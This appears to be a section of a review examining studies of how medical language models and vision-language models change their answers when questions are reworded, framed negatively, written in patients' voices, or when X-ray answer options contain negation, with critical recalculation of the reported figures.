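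The instructions told each model that it had been trained on the question set and should recall the answer, or else guess. The scores therefore reflect a mix of memory, clues in the options and sensible guesses. Cocchieri and colleagues interpret them as evidence of fragile shortcuts. This is consistent with how few questions the models got right in every version when the question was hidden (0.6–9.8%). But doctors weren't tested in the same way, and a doctor who saw only the options might also beat 25%.

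GPT-5-mini scored 3.5% on MedQA when the question was hidden and "None of the provided options" was the right answer, which means it almost never chose "none" when given only the options. Its correct guesses on the original questions would therefore become errors in the "none" version, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose GPT-5-mini knows the answer to a share $k$ of the MedQA questions and guesses the rest from the options, with 44.1% success. Its score of 94.4% on the original questions then gives:

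$$k + 0.441(1-k) = 0.944 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.90$$

If the model chose "none" whenever it could tell the answer was missing, it would score about 90% in the "none" version, but it scored 72.4%. The loss of correct guesses explains only about 4 points of the 22-point drop. The rest must come from questions where the model could pick the right answer from a list but didn't reject the alternatives when that answer was removed, including any where an alternative was acceptable.

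When a tester edits only the question, clues in the options can also make a model look more robust than it is. A model that chose its answers from the options alone would have a flip rate of zero under any paraphrase, apart from variation between runs. Combining paraphrased questions with hidden or changed options would reveal such a model. ReMedQA includes no paraphrases or synonyms, which Cocchieri and colleagues leave for future work.

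## Patients' wording: positive and negative framing, plain language and personal voice

Examiners and researchers wrote the questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. But patients asking about the same illnesses may already doubt a treatment, use everyday names for a disease, or describe their symptoms along with worries about money and family. Several recent experiments imitated such wording, and in one large study members of the public typed their own messages to chatbots.

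### Asking whether a treatment works or doesn't work

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models draw the same conclusion from the same evidence when a patient's question is framed positively and when it is framed negatively. The evidence came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the trials of a treatment. The researchers collected the abstracts of those trials, about five per review. A program extracted the treatment and the condition from 368 reviews and inserted them into 16 pairs of templates, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" This produced 5,888 question pairs in technical language. Another 726 pairs in plain language bring the total to 6,614.

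Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every question from the abstracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each answer by which way it implied the evidence pointed. For amantadine, a drug for fatigue in multiple sclerosis, the label recorded whether the answer implied that, compared with placebo, more patients improve, fewer improve, the same number improve, or the effect is uncertain. Two answers agree if they get the same label. This lets answers to opposite questions agree even when one is "yes" and the other "no", as they should be. It also avoids the ambiguity of a bare "no" to a question containing "not".

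The table shows how often two answers agreed for the questions in technical language.

| Questions | Same positive question twice (%) | Positive and negative question (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.2 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Four-turn conversations | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |

The first column of figures gives the repeat-run baseline. When the same question was repeated unchanged, the models' conclusions differed 23.8% of the time. Conclusions differed 28% of the time between opposite questions (72.0% agreement), so framing adds only 4.2 points, or about 15% of that disagreement. The rest comes from the models' default randomness and from errors by the judge.

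Yun and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which gave a coefficient of −0.219 for framing. Such a coefficient is the logarithm of a ratio of odds, where the odds are the share of pairs that agree divided by the share that don't. The percentages in the table give the same result:

$$e^{-0.219} \approx 0.80 \qquad\qquad \frac{72.0/28.0}{76.2/23.8} \approx \frac{2.57}{3.20} \approx 0.80$$

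Opposite framing therefore lowers the odds of agreement by about a fifth, which is equivalent to agreement falling by 4.2 percentage points, from 76.2% to 72.0%.

The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published standard error of 0.015 is probably too small, because it matches the value from treating about 94,000 pairs of answers as independent. Many of those pairs come from the same abstracts. The effect would still be clear if the standard error were three times as large.

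Yun and colleagues describe disagreements as contradictory conclusions, but a pair also counts as disagreeing if one answer implies "no difference" and the other "uncertain", which a patient might hardly notice. The judge can also be wrong. It got 66.7% right on a harder test of the same kind, and nobody systematically checked its labels in this experiment. Its mistakes probably lower the figures in both columns, so the models' true consistency may be higher than 76.2%. The baseline also repeats only the positive question. If answers to negative questions vary more from run to run, some of the 4.2 points may come from that variation rather than from a shift in the models' conclusions.

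The effect barely showed in similarity scores. Cosine similarity was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower between answers to opposite questions than between two answers to the same question.

### Whether the paired questions are equivalent

Yun and colleagues describe the paired questions as equivalent in meaning. Some are, but others aren't:

| Positive version | Negative version | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
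| Does X work for Y? | Does X not work for Y? | Yes, with yes and no swapped |
| How effective is X for Y? | How ineffective is X for Y? | Nearly; each hints at an answer |
| Is X safe for Y? | Is X dangerous for Y? | Nearly; a mild risk may be neither |
| Asks whether any studies found a benefit | Asks whether any studies found harm | No; both kinds of study can exist |
| Asks for a second opinion after a doctor recommended X | Asks for a second opinion after a doctor predicted that X would fail | No; the doctor's opinion differs |

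One pair consists of a request for studies showing that caffeine is good for asthma and a request for studies showing that it is harmful. Both could correctly be answered yes, since a drug can open the airways and also cause side effects. If one answer describes the benefit and the other describes the harm, both are correct, but the judge may give them different labels.

Six of the twelve single-question templates include an opinion from family, a friend, online testimonials, journal articles, an AI or a doctor. They test whether a model goes along with an opinion, which is a different weakness from misreading "not". A doctor's opinion is also some evidence, although the trials given to the model should normally count for more.

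The loose pairs can't explain the whole effect. Agreement was below the baseline for every type of question, and the effect was largest for "How effective" and "How ineffective", which ask about the same fact.

The positive and negative conversations are less closely matched. In the positive one, the patient asks how effective the treatment is, reports a friend's success and many good testimonials, asks for confirmation that it is safe, and then says, "I'll proceed with X as you recommended." The negative conversation reverses each step. These lines are fixed, so the patient says the model recommended the treatment even if it advised against it. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, though not for GPT-5.1 or one of the two small medical models.

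In the study by Yun and colleagues, the framing effect was clearly larger in conversations than in single questions, with coefficients of −0.404 and −0.159 (odds ratios of 0.67 and 0.85). The overall level of agreement did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.0503). Their templates also differed, so the number of turns may not be the only reason for the larger framing effect.

### Plain language made no measurable difference

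For the plain-language questions, a model simplified each treatment and condition to about the reading level of a ten-year-old. The research team, including a physician, reviewed the results and corrected more than a third of the treatment names. The questions followed only two templates, "How effective is X for Y?" and "Does X work for Y?", each with a negative version.

In plain language, agreement was 75.5% for repeated questions and 71.9% for opposite ones, compared with 76.1% and 71.5% in technical language. Neither the overall difference between the two styles (p = 0.86) nor the difference in the framing effect (p = 0.49) was significant.

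The agreement rates compare plain questions with other plain questions and technical ones with other technical ones. They show that models are about equally consistent in both styles, but not that a patient who writes "womb cancer" gets the same conclusion as a doctor who writes "uterine carcinosarcoma". Every model was also given the right abstracts. A chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different studies for the two terms, as Yun and colleagues point out. When Bolton and colleagues paraphrased PubMedQA questions but kept the abstracts, scores also barely changed.

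Some simplifications also removed information. "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" The plain version doesn't name the treatments, which can be identified only from the abstracts.

### The same case in three voices

Rewriting a whole case in a patient's voice had a larger effect than changing a few terms. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. One is a clinician's voice. In the "socioeconomic" voice, the patient talks about money and work. In the "cultural" voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and uses many metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then chose from the original answer options.

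Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. The two patient voices averaged 9.6 points below the clinical voice, which means 26% more wrong answers. All twelve models did worse in both patient voices, and the larger models showed no clear advantage.

The drop in accuracy understates how many answers changed. Singh and colleagues report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.57 between answers to questions in the clinical voice and answers to those in a patient voice. With four options and about 25% chance agreement, this corresponds to raw agreement of about 68%, so roughly one answer in three changed. The models always picked the most probable next word, so variation between runs should explain little of this.

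In one dementia case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude and forgetful and has trouble finding words, but has no hallucinations. The right answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia. Eight of 11 models chose it when the case was written in the clinical voice, but in the cultural voice, where the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

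Singh and colleagues conclude that the models took the metaphor for a symptom, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models gave exactly the same mix of answers when the case was told in the socioeconomic voice. In that version, the patient says "I ain't seeing things", and the full original case, including "no history of" hallucinations, follows at the end. The models may have overlooked the negation, or other details in the retellings, such as the longer account of the witchcraft accusation, may have misled them.

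### Did the retellings keep the facts?

The retellings differ in more than voice:

| | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 117 | 261 | 301 |
| Age given as a number (%) | 99.9 | 50.7 | 52.1 |
| At least one added detail of medical relevance (%) | 22.6 | 85.9 | 79.3 |
| Realism, rated by physicians (1 to 5) | 4.89 | 4.64 | 4.19 |

Added details, such as home remedies and exposures, can change a diagnosis, so Singh and colleagues measured the gap again on cases where such differences were small or absent.

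| Cases | Number | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| At most one relevant addition in each patient version | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age as a number in both patient versions | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both of these conditions | 106 | 6.5 |
| Original case included word for word (socioeconomic voice only) | 84 | 6.8 |

The last row covers 84 cases where the program accidentally pasted the original case after the patient's story. Missing facts can't explain the lower accuracy on these cases, though the extra story could have distracted the models. The two smallest groups still show a gap, but the true gaps could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 11 points.

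Three physicians read the retellings of 100 cases and reported no missing or altered fact in any of their 900 ratings. But when models turned the patients' stories back into clinical notes, 34% of the notes gave an age as a number that wasn't in the story, and those ages were typically off by eight years. This is hard to reconcile with the physicians' ratings, because many stories evidently didn't make the age clear.

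Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that they generated the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90, so the patient versions would have been more varied even if the voice had been the same. A second set of clinical retellings, generated at 0.90 and as long as the patient versions, would have shown how much accuracy falls from retelling alone. Without it, the 9.6 points measure the effect of these particular retellings, and the share due to voice is unknown.

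### Rewriting the story before answering

Of the several remedies Singh and colleagues tried, they favour one in which the model first rewrites the patient's story as a short clinical case, leaving out money, family pressure and metaphors, and then answers from the rewrite alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over eleven models. It excludes the twelfth, a medical model, because it couldn't produce usable rewrites.

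| Method | Clinical voice (%) | Patient voices (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6 | 58.6 | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Reason and ignore the style | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Extract facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

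Rewriting halves the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patient voices. Extracting the facts into a form narrows the gap just as much, but only because accuracy falls more in the clinical voice than in the patient voices. The gap alone is therefore a poor way to judge which method is best.

Rewriting and step-by-step reasoning both reach 58.6% in the patient voices, so rewriting has no advantage there. Reasoning does better in the clinical voice and leaves the original story unaltered. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods but haven't tested this.

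Rewriting helps partly because it makes the question clearer. After the rewrite, the model also receives the exam's original question sentence, which had been reworded in many of the stories. In the 207 cases where both stories already contained that sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points in the rest.

Some rewrites also contain invented measurements, which could do more harm in a clinic than awkward phrasing. A blood pressure, laboratory value, dose or similar measurement that wasn't in the story appeared in 29% of the rewrites from the socioeconomic voice and 19% of those from the cultural voice. About 12% of the invented values matched the original MedQA case, so the models had evidently memorised some cases.

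### Patient wording and stronger models

Stronger models may cope better with patients' wording. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 cases. The models rated how urgently each patient needed care on a four-step scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. A model rewrote each case as a patient's message without adding or removing facts. A physician then checked all 60 messages and replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content.

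| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with exam-style rules | 81.8 |
| Original | Free text | 80.6 |
| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4 |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7 |

With letter answers, the models did 2.6 points better on the patients' messages, though the originals also came with extra rules, such as a ban on asking questions. With free-text answers, they did 1.9 points worse. Both differences are much smaller than the 9.6-point gap in the smaller models. The better results could be due to stronger models, shorter and more carefully checked messages, or an easier task, since the answer key accepted two levels of urgency for 24 cases.

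How the researchers scored the answers mattered as much as how the patient wrote. On the four clearest emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 21% of letter answers and 50% of free-text answers to the same patient messages. In every free-text error, the model recommended same-day care, which the researchers scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that many free-text answers also included advice on when to go to hospital immediately, which a four-step scale can't capture.

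### Tone, typing errors and gender

A patient's tone or typing can change while the content stays the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine such edits to messages from 61 invented cancer patients and 147 people who had asked for medical advice on Reddit. They removed cases where the patient's gender was medically relevant.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each message. A program recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. The table shows percentage points above the repeat-run baseline, averaged over the models. The last column covers patients whom the model wrongly told to manage at home after the edit.

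| Edit | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
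| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Advice about managing at home changed much more than advice about seeing a clinician. The baseline is already subtracted, so random variation can't easily explain these figures. Colourful language had the largest effect, with more patients wrongly told to stay at home. That edit could change the meaning slightly, because a doctor might reasonably read "Oh god" as a sign of worse symptoms, but worse symptoms should lead to more care.

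Errors in the published examples of the edits make the exact figures doubtful. The message with extra spaces also contains the stray word "male" twice, although the patient is a woman, and the record with her gender removed lists it as "male". If the models saw the same text, the edit with extra spaces tested the effect of contradictory information rather than spacing. That would cast doubt on one of the main findings, that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. However, the errors may appear only in the published examples and not in the text the models saw.

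The other weakness is that a repeat of the experiment at temperature zero can't confirm the main results, because its baseline is unclear. Gourabathina and colleagues write that they assumed a baseline of 0%, but their table gives 24% for all three kinds of advice. If 24% is right, advice about managing at home changed only 1.5 percentage points more often than the baseline with colourful language, and only 0.2 points more often with capitals. If 0% is right, even capitals changed about a quarter of the advice.

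The same team gave models 1,333 edited exam and dermatology cases, either directly or through simulated conversations, and diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points. The fall was similar for every edit, from swapped genders to capital letters. Such different edits are unlikely to reduce accuracy equally, so something common to all the edited versions may have contributed.

### Comparing the models with physicians

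A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave the edited messages to ten physicians as well as five models. Both groups faced the same three decisions about home care, visits and tests. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the unedited case.

GPT-4o matched that vote 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and that of Qwen2.5 32B, an open model, by 15.9 points.

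The edits might have changed what care the patient needed, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority vote stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over the edits to tone and gender, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 |

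This is good evidence about the models, because physicians who read the edited cases still recommended the same care. It is not a fair comparison between models and physicians, because dropping every case on which the physicians' majority recommendation changed almost guarantees that their accuracy will stay the same. Even in the remaining cases, an edit may have altered details that matter for a diagnosis but not for these three broad decisions.

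The two experiments also differ in the direction of the errors. In the 2025 experiment, the edits made models more likely to withhold care that a patient needed. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and the edits often made this worse. The experiments used different models and different ways of getting an answer. Together they support the claim that tone affects advice, but not a general rule about whether it leads to too much care or too little.

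### When the public writes the messages

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people choose their own words. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them to name the relevant conditions and choose what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

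When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the comparison group. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. Participants' final answers included one less often still, by at least another 34 points. Participants' messages mainly affect the first drop, so even perfect handling of their wording would leave the larger second one. Part of the difference between the models' and participants' results may also come from the scoring, which required only one match. Participants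 listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had a better chance of a match.

Much of the first drop seems to come from missing facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the participant added more symptoms later. A message that leaves out the location of the pain is not a paraphrase of one that includes it, and no model can be expected to answer as if the location had been given.

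Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in what Bean and colleagues call very similar messages. One received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Both had mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a haemorrhage. The messages therefore differed in meaning. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because the three symptoms both mentioned can point to meningitis.

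The study shows that high scores on complete, well-written cases didn't carry over to conversations with the public. It can't show how much of the loss came from phrasing, because it randomised which tool people used, not how they worded their messages. It also used models from 2024 and participants who were acting out an illness. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly if they are frightened.

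Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and they had difficulty with different scenarios. Except for the original Reddit posts, the patients' words in all the wording experiments above also came from templates or language models, so the measured effects may be larger or smaller than those real patients would see.

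## Questions about chest X-rays: negated options and paraphrases

A tester can reword a question about an X-ray without changing the image. When researchers asked two widely used models which finding an X-ray showed, the models chose a false statement such as "No consolidation" about two thirds of the time. Rewording a yes-or-no question usually had a smaller effect, and some of the changed answers may have been correct.

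### How a model combines an image and a question

MedGemma is a family of medical vision-language models from Google. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes how the 4B version handles an X-ray. The model turns the image into 256 lists of numbers, one for each square of a 16 × 16 grid, and puts them before the words of the question. It then processes both together and writes an answer piece by piece, as a text-only model does. Because the image is only part of the input, the model can still answer mainly from the question's wording.

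CLIP-style models choose from candidate sentences instead of generating text. They turn the image and each sentence into embeddings and pick the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's.

The tests mostly ask about a few common findings:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Consolidation | Fluid or other material fills part of the lung instead of air |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid has collected around the lung |
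| Pneumothorax | Air has entered the space between the lung and the chest wall |
| Atelectasis | Part or all of a lung has lost air and shrunk |
| Cardiomegaly | The heart is enlarged |

Radiologists also report what they looked for and did not find, because the doctor who ordered the X-ray may need to rule out a condition such as a pneumothorax. Their reports therefore contain many phrases like "no pleural effusion". The negation can apply to only part of a finding. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, give the example "No large pleural effusion", which leaves open whether there is a small one. Phrases like "No consolidation" are common in these reports, so a model trained on them may be more likely to choose such an answer even when it is false.

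### Choosing "No consolidation" when there is consolidation

Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-ContraBench*, asked models, "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?" One question offers "Consolidation", "No consolidation" and "Atelectasis", and the X-ray shows consolidation. The main test has 235 questions like this, and the negated option is false in all of them. The questions are based on 82 examinations from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays.

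The table shows the models' choices as percentages. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two, so it may include a few unreadable answers.

| Model | Right finding | Negated option | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.2 | 65.1 | 4.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 31.5 | 65.1 | 3.4 |
| CheXagent | 37.9 | 3.0 | 59.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 51.9 | 44.7 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.6 | 11.5 | 31.9 |
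| GPT-4o | 62.6 | 10.6 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |

Nearly all the errors by Qwen and the two MedGemma models were denials of the finding that was present, and the models rarely chose the other finding. When MedGemma 4B chose the negated option, it gave that option on average about 120 times the probability of the correct one. For Qwen the ratio was about 60. Ordinary variation between runs would seldom reverse preferences this strong.

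Fang and colleagues repeated the test with 135,754 questions from CheXpert's much larger training set. MedGemma 4B got 33.1% right and chose the negated option 62.6% of the time. Qwen got 30.5% right and chose the negated option 65.3% of the time. This rules out a small, unlucky sample as the explanation for the earlier results, but the larger test has the same design and so the same weaknesses.

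The test hardly measures how well a model reads X-rays. LLaVA-Med has the best score in the table, but it got only 27.3% of 1,000 questions right on ReXVQA, an ordinary set of X-ray questions, where MedGemma 4B got 82.1%. The "other finding" may also be present in the image, since Fang and colleagues describe it only as another positive finding. If so, many of the answers counted as errors in the last column are correct, including most of GPT-4o's.

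The order of the options may matter too. The right answer seems to have been in the same position throughout the main test. In a related test, shuffling the options raised MedGemma 4B's accuracy from 24.1% to 46.9% and Qwen's from 0.4% to 16.6%. Position can't fully explain the results, because MedGemma 4B chose the negated option in every consolidation and pneumothorax case but in only 11% of atelectasis cases.

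Fang and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with two findings that were absent from the image, both worded positively. On the 210 questions where this was possible, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7% for MedGemma 4B and from 30.0% to 46.2% for Qwen. The negated option therefore probably causes many of their errors, though the edit also changed the other wrong option. Both models were still often wrong without a negated option, although they scored above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the negated option had helped it eliminate answers.

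### Four other ways to write "no"

If the models were reacting only to the word "No" at the start of an option, other wordings should fix the problem. Fang and colleagues tried four. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose the negated option.

| Wording of the negated option | MedGemma 4B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No consolidation | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Absence of consolidation | 75.7 | 59.6 |
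| Consolidation is not present | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| No evidence of consolidation | 91.5 | 71.5 |
| Clear of consolidation | 91.1 | 56.2 |

The error occurs with every wording, but its frequency varies widely. MedGemma 4B's accuracy was 39.1% with "is not present" and 7.7% with "no evidence of", although the options mean the same thing. "No evidence of" is common in radiology reports, which fits the idea that the model favours familiar phrases, but "clear of" lowered accuracy almost as much. Qwen was least accurate with the wording on which MedGemma was most accurate.

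### Step-by-step instructions

Fang and colleagues then gave three models a list of steps to follow before answering. The steps are to work out whether the question is about presence or absence, find the option that names the finding, and find the negated option. The list even includes an instruction to pick the present finding and avoid the negated form if the question asks what is present.

With these instructions, Qwen chose the negated option in 57 of the 235 questions, down from 153. MedGemma 4B also dropped from 153, but only to 122, although the instructions nearly gave the answer away. This is weak evidence about reasoning in general, because Fang and colleagues normally limited MedGemma 4B's answers to 16 tokens, roughly a dozen words. They may have done so here too, which would have left the model no room to reason in writing.

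The instructions had more mixed effects when the question asked which finding was absent. The options in these questions include "Edema" (fluid in the lungs) and "No edema", and the expected answer is the absent finding, "Edema". LLaVA-Med chose the negated option in 42 of 507 such questions without the instructions and, contrary to the instructions, in 446 with them. With the instructions, MedGemma 4B improved on these questions, choosing the negated option 282 times instead of 351, but got worse on 359 similar questions from another collection, choosing it 177 times instead of 79.

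These errors are less serious than the false denials. An answer of "No edema" to a question about what is absent probably reflects a correct reading of the X-ray, reported in the usual way. A short instruction on how to answer raised GPT-4o's score on the 507 questions from 2.2% to 57.2%, so much of its failure came from the form of its answers.

### A rule that corrects the answers

Fang and colleagues also wrote a small program that corrects the model's answers. It acts only if exactly one option is negated, the model chose that option, the question clearly asks what is present or absent, and one other option names the same finding. It then changes the answer to that other option. This raised MedGemma 4B's score on the main test from 31.5% to 96.6% and Qwen's from 30.2% to 95.3%. GPT-4o improved only from 62.6% to 73.2%, because most of its errors were of another kind.

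The program doesn't use the X-ray. In the main test, the right answer is always the finding that appears in two of the options, so anyone who noticed this could score 100% without seeing the image. The 96.6% score therefore doesn't show that MedGemma recognised the findings. Without a negated option to correct, it got 56.7% right.

Training the models on 4,000 questions in the same format raised both to 100%. Fang and colleagues warn that the models may have learned only to avoid options beginning with "No", much as models trained on CheckList examples learned shortcuts. A fairer test would include questions to which "No consolidation" is the right answer, such as "Which statement describes a clear X-ray?"

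The program also depends on a fixed list of phrases. Its original version missed all four alternative wordings in the main test, and Fang and colleagues had to add them by hand. On 30,000 ordinary ReXVQA questions, the program changed only 51 of MedGemma 4B's answers and raised accuracy from 80.36% to 80.45%, so the exact situation it corrects is evidently rare there. But MedGemma answered only 42.2% of the explicit negation questions in that set correctly, so its trouble with negation extends well beyond this format.

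### The same finding with and without "no"

CLIP-type models had already shown a similar problem. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark in which a model must pick the correct description of an image. On one set of everyday photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was present, but 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. The models often chose sentences that denied something visible in the picture. A model that overlooks the "not" in "This image does not include a dog" would judge the sentence a good match for a photograph of a dog.

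Alhamoud and colleagues had two medical models label chest X-rays, choosing first between "lung opacity" and "atelectasis", then between "shows lung opacity" and "does not show lung opacity". Performance was 15.8% lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH. But the two tasks differ in more than negation, and CONCH's developers built it for microscope images of tissue, not X-rays.

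Abbasi and colleagues made a closer comparison with MedNeg-Bench, which has 6,965 pairs of questions. Each question offers four descriptions of an X-ray, all covering the same three conditions. In each pair, one question uses negation, as in "No pneumonia is seen", and the other replaces it with a positive phrase, here "Aerated alveoli are seen" (alveoli are the lung's tiny air sacs). All seven medical CLIP-type models did worse on the version with negation.

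The likely reason is that models match the names of conditions to the image and ignore the "no". In the version with negation, all four descriptions name the same three conditions and differ mainly in which ones they negate, so a model that does this can't tell them apart. In the other version, the positive phrases give it different words to match.

Two radiologists helped choose the positive phrases, but some are poor substitutes. Individual alveoli, for example, can't be seen on a chest X-ray. "Fully expanded lungs" stands for no pneumothorax and "well-aerated expanded lungs" for no atelectasis, so the absence of two different conditions is described in almost the same way. The sentence for a patient with atelectasis but no pneumothorax would include both "atelectasis" and "fully expanded lungs", which contradict each other. Such flaws should make the positive version harder, though, so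 they don't explain why models did better on it.

### Training the layers that process negation

Abbasi and colleagues then used a method they call Negation-Aware Selective Training (NAST) to train CLIP to handle negation. They first produced nearly a million pairs of X-rays and captions, many with false alternative captions that change one detail. For "There is a small left pneumothorax", one alternative changes "small" to "large" and another reads "There is no pneumothorax".

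Next, they measured which layers of CLIP's text encoder matter most for negation. Take an X-ray without edema, a right caption ("There is no edema") and a wrong one ("There is severe edema"). Let $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ be their similarities to the image. The researchers process the right caption again, but at one position in one layer they insert the values from the wrong caption, which gives a new similarity $S_{\text{swapped}}$. The effect of that position is:

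$$\text{effect} = \frac{S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{swapped}}}{S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose the right caption scores 0.30, the wrong one 0.20 and the swapped version 0.23. The effect is 0.07 / 0.10 = 0.7, so this one position accounts for 70% of the difference between the two captions' scores. The largest effects were in the first four layers. NAST then changes the layers with larger effects more than the others during training.

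On MedNeg-Bench, CLIP's accuracy was originally 15.4 points lower with negation than without. Ordinary training on the new captions reduced the gap to 9.8 points, and NAST reduced it to 2.8. Abbasi and colleagues state that the gap narrowed because accuracy with negation rose, but for these models they publish only the gap, not the two accuracies.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the new captions rather than the choice of layers. On a harder task with five to seven captions per X-ray, CLIP chose the right one 24.6% of the time before training and 55.6% after NAST. A weaker setting, which spreads the changes more evenly across the layers, still reached 53.8%. When Abbasi and colleagues trained an earlier method and NAST on the same captions, the earlier method scored 52.1% and NAST scored 54.3%, so choosing the layers adds perhaps two points. Nobody has yet tried NAST on models that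 write their answers, such as MedGemma.

### Rewording yes-or-no questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested paraphrases with a benchmark of 19,748 questions about chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and Spain (PadChest). A GPT-4 model wrote three to five paraphrases of each question. The table shows flip rates, the percentage of questions for which at least one paraphrase changed the answer from yes to no or from no to yes.

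| Model | Spain (PadChest) | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 58.2 | 35.9 |
| RadFM | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 42.4 | 15.6 |
| CheXagent | 29.2 | 32.6 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 26.8 | 9.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 9.9 | 8.1 |

The models ran at temperature zero, which leaves little random variation. The flip rate depends on how many paraphrases a question has. MedGemma 4B flipped on 12.4% of the MIMIC-CXR questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% of those with five, while a single paraphrase changed its answer 4.8% of the time. Sadanandan and Behzadan dropped unclear answers such as "possibly", so a change from "yes" to "possibly" doesn't count as a flip.

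Flip rates varied widely with the type of edit. They were 25–35% for rewordings classed as "negation-adjacent" and 10–15% for changes in sentence structure. Swapping one word for a synonym had the smallest effect, at 6–8%, whereas brand-name swaps in exam questions lowered most models' scores by several points.

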